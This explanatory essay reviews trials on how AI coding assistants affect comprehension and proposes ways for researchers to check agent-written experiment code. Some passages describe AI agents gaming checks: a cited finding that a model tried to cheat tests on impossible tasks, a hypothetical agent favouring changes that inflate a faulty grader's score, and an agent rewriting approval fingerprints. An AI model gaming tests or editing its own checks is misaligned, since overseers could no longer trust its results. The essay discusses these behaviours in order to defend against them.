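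Everyone then took a quiz without AI. Its 14 questions covered Trio's concepts, what given pieces of code do, and how to find errors in code. The participants knew a quiz would follow, but they were told to finish the tasks as fast as they could.

The assistant group averaged 50% on the quiz and the hand-coding group 67%, according to Anthropic, whose fellowship programme supported the study. The widely reported "17% lower" score refers to this gap of 17 percentage points. The paper also gives the difference as 4.15 points out of 27, or 15% of the total. Cohen's d, the difference between the groups divided by the standard deviation, was 0.738 (p = 0.010), so the standard deviation was about 21 percentage points. The 95% confidence interval for the gap runs from about 4 to 27 percentage points, so the assistant group very probably learned less, but how much less is uncertain.

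The assistant group was about two minutes faster (23 minutes against 25), which could easily be chance (p = 0.39). Four of the 26 hand-coders ran out of time before finishing the second task, while everyone with the assistant finished it, so the time limit may hide part of the assistant's advantage. In a pilot with 20 people, the assistant group was significantly faster, partly because several hand-coders got stuck on ordinary Python syntax. Shen and Tamkin added syntax hints for the main trial, where the gain in speed was no longer significant. The gap in quiz scores was also much larger in the pilot (d = 1.7).

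Anthropic describes the participants as mostly junior. They were new to the library, but more than half reported at least seven years of coding experience.

### Six ways of using the assistant

Shen and Tamkin watched the screen recordings and sorted 24 of the 26 assistant users into six patterns:

| What the person did | People | Average quiz score | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Had the AI generate the code, then asked questions about it | 2 | 86% | 24 min |
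| Asked for code and an explanation together | 3 | 68% | 24 min |
| Asked only about concepts and wrote the code | 7 | 65% | 22 min |
| Had the AI write everything | 4 | 39% | 19.5 min |
| Began with questions, then left all the coding to the AI | 4 | 35% | 22 min |
| Repeatedly asked the AI to debug or check the code | 4 | 24% | 31 min |

The pattern in the top row matters most for research because it is the closest to reviewing an agent's work. These two people let the AI write the code, like the four who scored 39%, but then spent a few more minutes asking questions about it. They still finished slightly sooner than the average person who coded by hand.

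But two people are very little evidence. With a standard deviation of 21 points, the average of two scores has a standard error of about 15 points, and roughly one in ten random pairs from the hand-coding group would average 86% or more. The trial therefore can't show that generating code and asking questions about it teaches as much as writing it, let alone more.

The patterns also divide the assistant users suspiciously well. The twelve people in the top three rows averaged 69%, and the twelve in the bottom three averaged 33%. Sorting people by score and cutting the list in half would produce a similar gap (33 points if scores are normally distributed). Shen and Tamkin chose the patterns after watching the recordings, so the patterns still need a test on new participants.

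Cause and effect could also run the other way. Someone who is lost will keep asking the AI to fix the code, and will probably do badly on the quiz for the same reason. Anthropic acknowledges that the analysis does not show that the patterns caused the scores.

### Building a website with an agent

In Shen and Tamkin's first two pilots, between a quarter and a third of the participants assigned to work without AI used it anyway. Balepur, Baumler and colleagues (2026) reduced this problem in *(Im)Paired Programming* by giving everyone an AI. They asked 54 computer science students to build a browser game, a variant of tic-tac-toe on a 5 × 5 board with two symbols placed per turn. All of them used GPT-4.1. One group had an agent that edited the code directly, and the students could accept or reject its changes. The other group had a chatbot that could not see their code and gave only generic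 snippets of up to five lines, so the students had to write or adapt the code.

The agent group finished faster and met more of the requirements. The students then answered 12 questions about their own code from memory, apart from any snippet that a question showed. GPT-5.2 tailored the questions to each student's program. One question showed a line that defines the game's status message and asked what would happen if its identifier changed but the rest of the code stayed the same. (The message would never update, because the script looks for the old identifier.)

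| Question | Agent group | Chatbot group | p |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which of these names are in your code? | 70% | 79% | 0.035 |
| Which of two equivalent snippets is yours? | 59% | 96% | < 0.001 |
| What is this piece of code for? | 63% | 86% | 0.004 |
| What would happen if this changed? | 74% | 75% | 0.92 |

The agent group averaged about 67% over the four types, and the chatbot group averaged 84%. The gap was largest on recognising one's own snippet, which is mainly a test of memory because both snippets do the same thing. A researcher checking a script can open the file, so this matters less than knowing what the code is for, and the agent group was also well behind on that. The groups did equally well on the effects of a change, the type most like asking what happens if > becomes ≥, but that result is imprecise and the agent group's true score could be up to 18 points lower.

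The agent group also had more to remember, because its main scripts averaged 125 lines, compared with 83. Balepur and colleagues checked whether the chatbot group's less complete games had led to easier questions, and found that accuracy on the first task barely predicted comprehension.

Finally, the students had 20 minutes to extend their games, for example by adding a reset button. This time both groups had the chatbot. The agent group scored 4 percentage points higher, a difference that could easily be chance (p = 0.71). Balepur and colleagues estimate that starting from a better program raised the agent group's score by about 18 points, and that understanding the program less lowered it by about 20. These estimates come from a statistical model of who did well, and the trial did not vary comprehension by itself.

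The students seemed to know how well they understood their code, since their ratings of their own understanding accounted for about a third of the variation in comprehension scores. In *When AI Is Wrong on Purpose* (2026), a study of how students respond to faulty AI code, about 64% agreed that they understood their own code better than AI-generated code, and fewer than 6% disagreed.

### Accepting edits file by file

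The agent group could deal with proposed changes in several ways, and Balepur and colleagues compared the students who used each one:

| Way of handling the agent's edits | Students | Comprehension | Score on a quiz before the task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sent the next prompt, which accepted the edits automatically | 6 | 0.615 | 0.603 |
| Rejected or changed edits by hand | 15 | 0.661 | 0.682 |
| Clicked "Accept All" | 20 | 0.664 | 0.669 |
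| Accepted each file separately | 7 | 0.777 | 0.714 |

Comprehension was higher with careful review (0.777 versus 0.615), but Balepur and colleagues call this comparison exploratory, and there are several reasons to be cautious about concluding that careful review caused the difference.

The students chose how to review, and those who went file by file already knew more about web programming. In a regression that includes this knowledge, a difference of 0.111 on the earlier quiz corresponds to a difference of about 0.056 in comprehension, or a third of the gap between the top and bottom rows. Other differences between the students, such as patience, may explain some of the rest.

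The rows also overlap. A student who used three ways of accepting edits counts three times, so the rows add up to 48 although the agent group had only 27 students. The two extreme rows contain six and seven people. The same part of the paper also compares four styles of prompting and four measures of code readability, and with that many comparisons some large differences will appear by chance.

Even the students who accepted edits file by file scored below the chatbot group's average of about 0.84. This suggests that clicking through changes teaches less than writing code, but students may have accepted files without reading them. The trial randomly assigned students to tools but let them decide how carefully to review, so a test of careful review would also have to assign the level of care.

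### Recall after two days, and a study of Copilot

*Your Programming Students' Cognition with ChatGPT* (Bergh and Vassar, September 2026) measured what 55 computer science undergraduates remembered after a programming exercise. The students, who were in or just past their first programming course, had 30 minutes to complete three short C programs, using either ChatGPT-4.5 or Google search with its AI features switched off. They then answered ten open questions without seeing their code, and answered the same questions again 48 hours later. Three markers scored the answers without knowing which group each student was in.

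| | With ChatGPT | With web search |
|---|---|---|
| Score on the programs | 89% | 69% |
| Recall straight after the tasks | 41% | 53% |
| Recall after 48 hours | 39% | 52% |
| Average time on the tasks | 16.4 min | 24.1 min |

Both gaps in recall were statistically significant (p = 0.010 and p = 0.005). The groups forgot at about the same rate, so the difference arose during the work. Immediately afterwards, 85% of the search group and 48% of the ChatGPT group could accurately write down a line of their own code.

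The ChatGPT group also spent about a third less time on the tasks, and the experiment cannot separate the effect of time from that of how the students worked. Bergh and Vassar did not adjust for time because ChatGPT caused the time difference, so adjusting would remove part of the effect they wanted to measure. Of the 29 students in the group, 15 pasted in the task and accepted the solution, while 14 wrote their own code and used ChatGPT only to check or debug it. The gap might be wider for those who only pasted.

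Qiao, Shihab and colleagues (2025) found no clear difference in how well students understood a codebase after working on it with and without AI. Fifteen graduate students added features to an unfamiliar web application of 3,818 lines, first without AI and then with GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant built into the editor. They passed an average of 7.2 of 13 tests with Copilot and 4.2 without it. They scored 48% on comprehension with Copilot and 52% without it (p = 0.59).

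All the students used Copilot second, when they already knew the application. This should have raised their scores with Copilot, so it may have hidden some harm, although tiredness would have had the opposite effect. A study of 15 people can also miss a moderate difference.

Qiao and colleagues calculated five correlations between how much students' performance improved with Copilot and how their scores changed on each type of question. None was significant after correction for multiple comparisons. The smallest p-value was for predicting the effect of removing code, which the students who improved most with Copilot tended to get worse at (a correlation of −0.57, p = 0.026 before correction). The correction multiplies the smallest of five p-values by 5 × (1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + 1/4 + 1/5), or about 11.4, which gives 0.30.

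The eight students who understood the code best while using Copilot went back an average of 10.8 times to look at the code after writing some of it, compared with 2.3 times for the other seven. Those seven spent three times as large a share of their session reading Copilot's replies. Going back to look may help people understand code, but students who already understand it may also be more inclined to look.

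### Effort and error messages

Shen and Tamkin favour the explanation that people learn by running into errors and fixing them. The median participant who coded by hand met three errors, and the median assistant user met one. Many of these were typing mistakes, but some came from the way Trio works. For example, a programmer who forgets the keyword `await` before certain functions gets a warning that the function never ran. Fixing this teaches what `await` does, which was a topic on the quiz. The gap between the groups' quiz scores was also widest on the questions about finding errors, although Shen and Tamkin had not planned this comparison.

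If this explanation is right, writing a training script by hand would teach the researcher about the mistakes that make it crash, but perhaps little about those that produce no error message, such as a wrong loss mask or a leaking feature. None of the trials tested this.

A second explanation is mental effort. Bergh and Vassar's students rated their effort on a nine-point scale after each task. Both groups gave the easiest task about the same rating. From the first task to the second, the rating rose by 1.0 point with ChatGPT and by 2.3 points without it. The researchers also recorded pupil size and heart rate but found no significant differences, and much of the heart-rate data was unusable.

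Typing code does not seem to teach much in itself. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, nine people pasted the assistant's code and nine retyped it. Those who retyped it took about as long as the people without AI, but scored no better on the quiz than those who pasted.

### Could the saved time go into understanding?

In *How does AI impact skill formation?*, the software engineer Goedecke uses the same observation to criticise the trial's result on speed. He notes that the assistant users were 25% faster if we leave out those who retyped the AI's code. He says half of the group retyped, which is right only if we include four people who mixed pasting and typing. He also finds it odd that a study backed by Anthropic used GPT-4o, an old model from a competitor. Another critique, *Reviewing "How AI Impacts Skill Formation"*, calls the trial weak but its findings interesting.

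Goedecke considers it obvious that handing a task to an AI teaches less than doing it by hand, but he disputes that people who use AI must therefore learn less overall. Someone who learns 75% as much from each task but finishes twice as many learns 1.5 times as much in total. Programmers could also set aside time to study their code, perhaps a fifth of their working week.

The break-even point in his example is 1/0.75, or 1.33 times as many tasks. In Shen and Tamkin's trial, the assistant users took 23 minutes and the hand-coders 25, so the assistant users could do only 1.09 times as many tasks in the same time. With current agents the ratio could be much higher. But the 75% is probably too high, even though it happens to match the ratio of quiz scores (50/67), because a person who had skipped the tasks would not score zero on the quiz. If such a person scored 30%, the assistant group learned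 20 points and the hand-coders 37, which is 54% as much.

The same problem affects any comparison of learning per minute. Bergh and Vassar's ChatGPT users scored 2.5 points of recall per minute of work and the others 2.2, but the order reverses if a student who had never seen the tasks would score more than about 15%.

Total learning is also the wrong measure when a paper's result depends on one script, because understanding half of each of six scripts does not help if the error is in the half of that script the researcher doesn't understand. For research, a better version of Goedecke's argument is that the time saved could be spent studying the same code.

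No trial tests this directly, because none required AI users to spend the time they saved on studying the code and then compared them with people who had written it. The two people who generated code and then questioned it fit the idea that reviewing need not teach less, since their questions seem to have taken only a few minutes. The website trial points slightly the other way. The six students who asked the agent to explain the code had the lowest average comprehension of any prompting style (0.635). The nine who told the agent in technical terms what to change, such as which element should contain the status message, had the highest (0.743). Perhaps "explain the whole project" is too vague a request to teach much, or perhaps the students who made it were already confused.

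### From short tasks to experiment code

The trials support a narrower claim than their headlines suggest. People who let an AI write code, and who have no particular reason to study it, usually understand or remember it less well than people who write it themselves. Three of the four trials found this, and the smallest found no clear difference:

| Trial | Participants | AI tool | Longest coding task | Score with AI and without it |
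|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shen and Tamkin | 52 programmers new to the library | GPT-4o chat | 35 min | 50% and 67% |
| Balepur and colleagues | 54 students | GPT-4.1 agent | 50 min | about 67% and 84% (with a restricted chatbot) |
| Bergh and Vassar | 55 undergraduates | ChatGPT-4.5 | 30 min | 41% and 53% |
| Qiao and colleagues | 15 graduate students | Copilot | 30 min | 48% and 52% |

The conditions in these trials differ from those of a researcher checking an experiment. A researcher may work with the same scripts for months, whereas the longest gap between a task and a test in these trials was 48 hours. A researcher also has more reason to understand the code, because a wrong result would appear under their name. Participants in the Trio trial received a flat fee, and the students who built the game did not know they would be asked questions afterward.

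Prior knowledge probably matters too. In the website trial, students who already knew more about web programming understood their code better, whether or not an agent had written it. A researcher who knows the statistics or the physics may therefore lose less by delegating the code than a beginner.

The models were also old. Shen and Tamkin expect agents to reduce learning more than their chat assistant did, because agents leave the user less to do. Better models also make fewer mistakes for the user to notice and fix. But a newer model might explain its code better and leave the user more time to study it.

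The biggest gap in the trials is that none measured whether people who review experiment code catch more or fewer silent errors than people who write it. Their tasks involved a library, a game, small C programs and a web application. The debugging questions on the Trio quiz come closest, but they tested knowledge of the library, not of an experiment's design.

In *Non-programmers Assessing AI-Generated Code* (2025), marketing and sales professionals examined AI-made analyses of marketing data. They often missed critical flaws, many of which needed no technical knowledge to recognise, despite plain-language explanations of the code, repeated warnings that the AI often makes mistakes, and instructions to look for them. Dividing each analysis into clear steps, with alternatives for every decision, helped, but participants often struggled to reason through them. The participants were not researchers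 and nobody wrote the analysis by hand for comparison, so the study does not measure what is lost by reviewing code instead of writing it.

*There must be an error here! Experimental evidence on coding errors' biases* (2025) is a useful model for the missing trial. Participants analysed data from an invented education experiment in 480 schools. To test whether people were more likely to debug when a result surprised them, the researchers randomly gave participants different versions of the data, so that a coding error would lead to either an expected or an unexpected result.

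A trial of reviewing could give three groups a similar task. One group would write the analysis by hand, another would review an agent's analysis and stop when satisfied, and the third would also review one but have to spend the saved time questioning and testing the code. The dataset would contain a trap, such as patients exactly on an inclusion boundary or three visits for each patient, and the outcome would be whether the final result is right. If 50% of one group and 70% of another avoided the trap, the trial would need about 90 people per group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, more than three times the size of the groups in the Trio trial.

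## What the cases share, and how much code a researcher must read

The trials measured how well people understood code, not whether they caught its errors. The cases that contained errors are better evidence of which checks work:

| Case | Kind of error | What exposed it | What would have missed it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fine-tuning script | A loss that included the prompt | Printing the tokens that count | The falling loss curve; overfitting one batch |
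| Electricity forecasts | Probable leakage through the features | An error too low to believe | Checking only the shared evaluation code |
| METR's time horizon | A counting rule that decided the score | Calculating the score under all three rules | The confidence interval under any one rule |
| Harmfulness grader | A fallback that turned unreadable replies into "harmless" | Counting each kind of verdict | Counting only the total; a larger sample |
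| Physics paper | Adjusted plots; a formula from the wrong system | An expert's questions about specific terms | General requests to look for mistakes |
| Eye-hospital data | A > in place of ≥ | The published number of patients | The median; repeating the agent's run |
| rustar-aligner | Read quality at twice the correct value | Running a complete analysis pipeline | The agreement rate for read positions |
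| FrozenLake study | A game in which the baseline never failed | An AI evaluator, after the run | Unit tests; a second implementation |
| Astrophysics audit | False alarms from an AI checker | An astrophysicist who knew the papers | Counting the flags |

In most rows, information from outside the tested code, such as a published count or an expert's knowledge, revealed the error. The checks that missed it usually relied on the same code, data or model that caused it. For example, a loss computed from the wrong labels can still fall, and a second session of the same model can repeat the mistake. METR's case is different because the code contained no mistake, and only the alternative scores show how much the result depends on the scoring rule.

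Someone who read the script alongside the study's plan could have caught the wrong mask, the fallback and the inequality, and perhaps the leaking feature. They would probably have missed the physics formula, which looked natural even to an expert. They would have had to run the FrozenLake baseline to see that it never falls. Reading is therefore one useful check among several, and people disagree about whether researchers can skip it.

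### Letting the agent check its own work

Boris Cherny, who created Anthropic's coding agent Claude Code, published "Steps of AI Adoption" on July 16, 2026. It describes steps by which a team hands more and more of its programming to agents. At step 3, people intervene only for exceptions, and the safeguards are automatic reviews and control over the information the agents receive. Cherny writes that a team at this step asks what information the agent lacked and how to supply it in future, and no longer asks whether anyone read the code.

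Cherny wrote that Anthropic was on step 3 and that he had just reached step 4 himself. *Comprehension Audits to Mitigate Risks from Automated AI Research* (Bodkin, Sokhansanj and Hadfield, 2026) quotes his summary of step 4, in which hundreds or thousands of agents run, Claude starts most of them, and people "steer by intent and monitor by exception".

He says progress through the steps depends on "giving Claude ways to verify its own work end to end". In January, InfoQ (2026) had already reported this as his most important tip. Anthropic explains in its training material that if a fault goes unnoticed until a tester finds it days later, a person has to check everything the agent produced and becomes the bottleneck. The agent should therefore run the tests, build the program or take a screenshot, and keep working until the check passes. A second agent with a fresh context can make the final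 check, so that the assumptions behind the code do not influence the verdict.

This approach suits software that many people use. Cherny told Platformer that he had not written a line of code in more than six months and that coding was effectively "solved" for the kind of work he does. He works on a product, Claude Code, and Anthropic's *Running an AI-native engineering org* describes how its team builds a prototype, gives it to many colleagues and acts on their feedback. If a button stops working, someone complains. An analysis script may have only one user, who is running it because they don't know the answer and so may not notice a wrong one.

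Researchers are reading less code too. Bodkin and colleagues quote Daniel Selsam of OpenAI, who wrote, "I myself barely look at raw code anymore". He also thinks researchers are losing the ability and the will to take ownership of research done by models.

### Errors that repeated runs leave in place

Bodkin and colleagues hold that approving AI-written work without understanding it is meaningless. The strongest argument for their view is that a cycle of running, checking and correcting removes only the errors its checks can detect. An error that raises the score is easy to miss because it looks like progress and doesn't get the attention that a drop would.

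Suppose the agent in the hypothetical study of users' wrong answers scores each reply with this line:

```python
resisted = wrong_answer not in reply[:1000]
```

The code looks only at the first 1,000 characters and counts the model as resisting if the user's wrong answer does not appear there. Suppose a training method makes the model's replies longer, so that 40% of them reach the limit before giving an answer. If the model still gives in to the user half the time, and long replies are equally common whether it gives in or not, the code reports a resistance rate of 50% + 0.4 × 50% = 70%. An agent that keeps any change that raises the score will favour even longer replies. When 80% of them run past the limit, the reported rate is 90%, although the model gives in as often as before.

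Repeating the experiment with new seeds would reproduce the result, and tests that check whether every prompt has a reply and every reply has a verdict would pass. The team might also abandon a good method, because one that produces short, honest answers would rank below the long-winded one.

Counting the replies that contain a final answer would have exposed the problem immediately, so someone on Cherny's side could answer that the agent only lacked a good check. But somebody has to suspect the scoring rule first, by reading either that line of code or a few replies. The example also partly supports Cherny, since the researcher needed to read only one line, not the whole program. A check can catch this kind of error only if it doesn't take its definitions from the code.

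### Why undetected errors cost more in alignment research

In most fields, a wrong result has a good chance of coming to light later, when other experiments or real products fail. *Automated alignment is harder than you think* (2026), by Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK's AI Security Institute, argues that AI alignment lacks this protection, because nobody can safely put a powerful model in a dangerous situation to see whether it misbehaves. According to the paper, safety teams instead have to combine indirect evidence, such as honesty tests, into an overall estimate of the risk. If the estimate is too optimistic, a developer could release a dangerous model before anyone finds the mistake.

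The evidence is hard to combine because the errors may be related, as when the three AI models in the physics project missed the same terms. If several experiments use the same grading script, one bug in it can make a model look safe in all of them when it isn't. A researcher with little time should therefore start with the code that affects the most results.

Bowkis and colleagues also expect AI-made errors to be harder to spot than human ones. Training rewards work that convinces human judges, so the mistakes that remain tend to be the ones judges miss. Agents can also make mistakes that a person would be unlikely to make, such as naming a file `scheming_test.py`, which reveals the test's purpose to the model under test. A reviewer could read every line in the file and overlook its name.

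Checks that the agent can influence are a weak defence. Bowkis and colleagues cite Anthropic's finding that Claude Opus 4.7 tried to cheat the tests 45% of the time on impossible coding tasks. Such tasks are an extreme case, but an agent told to keep working until a faulty test passes is in much the same position.

Bowkis and colleagues call a task "crisp" if experts can readily agree on whether the answer is right, and "fuzzy" if experts can't. Their use of writing experiment code as an example of a crisp task is open to dispute. The label fits a programming contest, where hidden tests determine whether the code is correct, much better than a study. With the eye-hospital data, the agent's plans were sound and its scripts ran, but most of the scripts selected the wrong patients. Bowkis and colleagues acknowledge that tasks which appear crisp contain many judgement calls about details. If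 experiment code is fuzzy, their worry about undetected errors applies to more of the work than their example suggests.

### What happened to review when output doubled

Even a researcher who wants to read everything may not manage it. *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026) followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's technology chief set a goal of using AI to double, within a year, each engineer's average number of merged pull requests (proposed sets of changes that colleagues can review before they become part of the main code). The average more than doubled, from 21.2 per active developer per month in early 2025 to 44.3 in April 2026.

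The total number of pull requests grew even faster, to 3.1 times the earlier level, because there were more developers. The number of reviewers grew to only 1.5 times the earlier level, so each had about twice as much to review. The share of pull requests that a person reviewed fell from 89% to 68%, and the share that an AI tool reviewed rose from about 19% to about 84%. The share with at least one comment from a human reviewer fell from about 39% to 21%.

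Applying these shares to the growth in volume gives a rough idea of the numbers:

| | At the start | At the end |
|---|---|---|
| All pull requests | 100 | 310 |
| A person reviewed it | 89 | 211 |
| A person reviewed it and wrote a comment | 39 | 65 |
| No person reviewed it | 11 | 99 |

People commented on about two-thirds more pull requests than before, but the amount of code that no person had reviewed grew ninefold. The median reviewer wrote comments in about three reviews a month throughout, while the number of approvals without a comment roughly doubled.

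The quality measures did not get worse. The share of pull requests that undid an earlier change fell slightly, and developers were no more likely to follow an AI-written change with a bug fix than with a new feature. He and colleagues take this as evidence against a sudden drop in quality, but warn that such measures miss many defects. They would be especially likely to miss silent errors in research, because people undo a faulty change only after someone notices the fault.

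The company was also unusually favourable to AI, with no spending limits on the tools. Developers decided for themselves when to start using them, so the whole increase can't be attributed to AI. The researchers' more cautious estimate is a factor of 1.46.

Open-source AI projects show a similar strain. Bodkin and colleagues found that by June 2026, human reviewers wrote 36% as many comments per thousand lines on pull requests with signs of AI use as reviewers had on all pull requests in early 2024. The figure for other pull requests was 46%. Regular contributors who showed signs of using AI submitted about three times as much code as before (the median increase was 202%). Spreading the same number of comments over three times as much code would lower the rate to 33%, so reviewers may be paying as much attention in total as before, but across more code.

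*On Autopilot?* (2026) found that most open-source pull requests co-written by a person and AI were closed without explicit review. Developers who did not own the code they were changing got such changes approved faster and with less scrutiny than core members did.

### Dividing the effort by risk

Neither reading everything nor reading nothing makes good use of a researcher's time. The cases suggest three levels of checking:

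- Read line by line the code that defines the measurement: the rules for selecting data, the loss mask, the split into training and test sets, the grader and the main statistic. An error here changes what the reported number means, and the output often looks normal.
- Test the rest by its behaviour. Model loading, the training loop and the plotting script have to produce effects that a researcher can check from outside, such as a known loss or a correct plot of invented data.
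- Read a sample of the agent's transcripts, to find problems that the final files no longer show.

This division is a judgement based on the cases, not the result of a trial. Its weakness is that any file can contain a line that affects the measurement. For example, a plotting script that drops missing values can change the average in the figure. It helps to tell the agent to keep all the measurement code in a few small files and to search the other files for fallbacks and filters.

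The code also has to stay the same after someone has read it. An agent that returns to the project a week later may alter the grader while fixing something else. The researcher can store a fingerprint of each file after reading it and have the experiment compare them at the start of every run:

```python
approved = json.loads(Path("/approved/hashes.json").read_text())
for name, old in approved.items():
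    new = hashlib.sha256(Path(name).read_bytes()).hexdigest()
    assert new == old, f"{name} has changed since someone read it"
```

The agent must not have permission to write to the `/approved` folder or edit this check, since it could otherwise update the fingerprints itself. The check also misses changes outside the listed files. For example, if the length limit for replies is in an unlisted settings file, an agent can shorten it without changing the grader.

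Bodkin and colleagues propose a stricter standard for companies that develop the most advanced AI models. Independent auditors would pick a piece of research and call in the people responsible at short notice to explain it without help from AI. At least one of them would need to answer any question about the design, the behaviour of the code and how the work proceeded. If they failed, the company would have to stop releasing anything that depends on the work until someone understood it.

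Nobody has tried such audits yet. The proposed pilot of 22 audits would take about 1,000 hours of the auditors' time and 150 hours of the company's, or 52 hours per audit, so a small research group could not copy it. The audits would test only understanding, since the proposal does not count errors of scientific judgement as failures. A team could pass by explaining perfectly how its program crosses the ice in FrozenLake, even if the baseline never falls into a hole.

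### One study in eight hours

Suppose the agent has written 900 lines of code for the hypothetical study of users' wrong answers, and the researcher has one working day to check them. About a quarter of the lines define the measurement:

| Part | Lines | Check | Time |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected results | – | Write them down before the first run | 20 min |
| Data selection | 60 | Read; count the rows after every step | 40 min |
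| Split | 20 | Read; search for problems that are in both sets | 20 min |
| Loss mask | 40 | Read; print the tokens that count | 40 min |
| Grader | 60 | Read; grade 50 answers by hand | 90 min |
| Main statistic | 40 | Read; recompute it from the saved verdicts | 60 min |
| Model loading and training | 350 | Compare the starting loss with one computed by hand; test a padded batch; compare the model with a copy of itself | 80 min |
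| Figures, logs and settings | 330 | Plot invented data; search for fallbacks | 30 min |
| Transcripts | – | Read nine at random | 100 min |

Reading the 220 lines of measurement code at four lines a minute takes 55 minutes. The other 195 minutes in those five rows go to testing that code, because a person can read a line several times and still miss a mistake in it. Reading the other 680 lines at the same pace would take 170 minutes, nearly all the time set aside for the training tests and the transcripts. A researcher who used the time that way would have read every line but would not know whether the model had loaded correctly or how many analyses the agent had tried.

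The researcher spends more time on the grader than on any other part of the code because all the results pass through it. The hand-graded answers should include some from the model before fine-tuning and some from after, since the grader may make different errors on the two.

Behaviour tests can also show whether the team has interpreted the result correctly. zihaoliu suggests testing that a model's refusal rate does not depend on the user's name. Here the researcher could change the user's name and reword the message that proposes the wrong answer. If the model resists only the original wording, it has learned to recognise a template.

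Nine transcripts are enough to find common problems but not rare ones. If a problem occurs in a fraction f of the sessions, the chance of finding it in at least one of n random transcripts is 1 − (1 − f)ⁿ. With nine transcripts, that chance is about 90% if a quarter of the sessions have the problem and 37% if 5% do. In the 5% case, a 90% chance would take 45 transcripts. The researcher should also read the session that produced the final numbers, even if it isn't in the random sample.

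Someone with only two hours could print the tokens that count (10 minutes), count the rows after each step (10), read the grader (20), grade 30 answers by hand (40) and recompute the main result (40). These checks leave out the training tests and the transcripts, so they suit a trial run better than a result that others will rely on.

### Practising the checks

Checking depends on skill as well as time. Anthropic interviewed Claude users, most of whom had used it daily for at least six months, about how they judge its answers. They most often compared the answers with an outside source, and their biggest obstacle was a lack of expertise. People who volunteer for such interviews may be more careful than most, and Anthropic does not claim that the findings apply to other users.

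The problem is probably worse for newcomers. Auslander (2026), in *Ten simple rules for responsible use of AI and LLMs*, points out that AI has opened computational biology to laboratory scientists and clinicians with little training in computing. Such a researcher may know which patients belong in a study but not recognise the line of code that removes some of them. They could go through the measurement code with a colleague who knows the programming language, explaining what the study needs while the colleague explains what each line does.

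Researchers can practise in four ways, which differ in how much evidence supports them.

**Researchers should write down the expected result before a run.** The prediction should include a range and a reason, for example "the original model will give in on 40% to 60% of the problems, because it did so in the pilot". A rate of 5% would then prompt the team to look for an error, even if they had hoped for a low rate. The evidence for this practice is indirect. Scientists in the laboratories Nuzzo described gave expected results little or no scrutiny, which shows that the problem exists but not that written predictions solve it. A prediction can also do harm if the researcher treats a match as proof. Schwartz's first draft matched his expectations but was full of errors.

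**A researcher can write a test before the agent writes the code.** The researcher chooses a few inputs, works out the answers by hand and keeps at least one test away from the agent. In the experiment by Konstantinou and colleagues, AI models wrote the tests, and those written before the code detected more faults than those written afterwards, but even the better ones missed three-quarters of the faults. A person who reads the agent's code before writing tests could also be misled by it, though the experiment did not examine this.

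**Reimplementing the central calculation** means writing the main statistic again from the study's plan, without looking at the agent's version, and comparing the two on the same data. This method has the strongest support for finding errors. Tran and Dang found 17 faults by building a training pipeline twice, and comparison with reference values exposed the errors in the eye-hospital analyses. Reimplementing may also help the researcher understand the calculation, since most of the trials on learning found that people who wrote code knew it better than those who let an AI write it. Those trials did not measure whether rewriting one function makes someone better at finding errors in other scripts.

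**Finding planted errors** is an exercise in which a colleague changes one line in a copy of the script and the researcher has half an hour to find it. In the 2008 experiment, reviewers caught only 27% of the errors planted in medical papers, though that figure does not show how much practice would help. Finding planted errors gives the clearest feedback of these exercises because it is the only one in which the researcher knows how many errors there were to find.

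A fifth exercise is to explain the code to someone else without using AI, which is a less laborious version of the audits that Bodkin and colleagues propose. They cite a 1996 experiment by Mosier and colleagues in which people who felt accountable for their decisions checked more and relied less on automated advice. A colleague could pick one of the measurement files and ask what happens to a blank answer, or to a patient exactly on the boundary. If the researcher has to look up the answer, that file is worth reading again.

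A record of these exercises can show which kinds of error a researcher tends to miss. Suppose a researcher looks for 20 planted errors over a few months and finds 9 of the 10 in data selection but only 3 of the 10 in the statistics. With so few errors the exact rates are uncertain, but a gap this large is unlikely to be chance (p = 0.02 by Fisher's exact test). In the next study, the researcher should spend more time on the statistics or ask a statistician to read those 40 lines.
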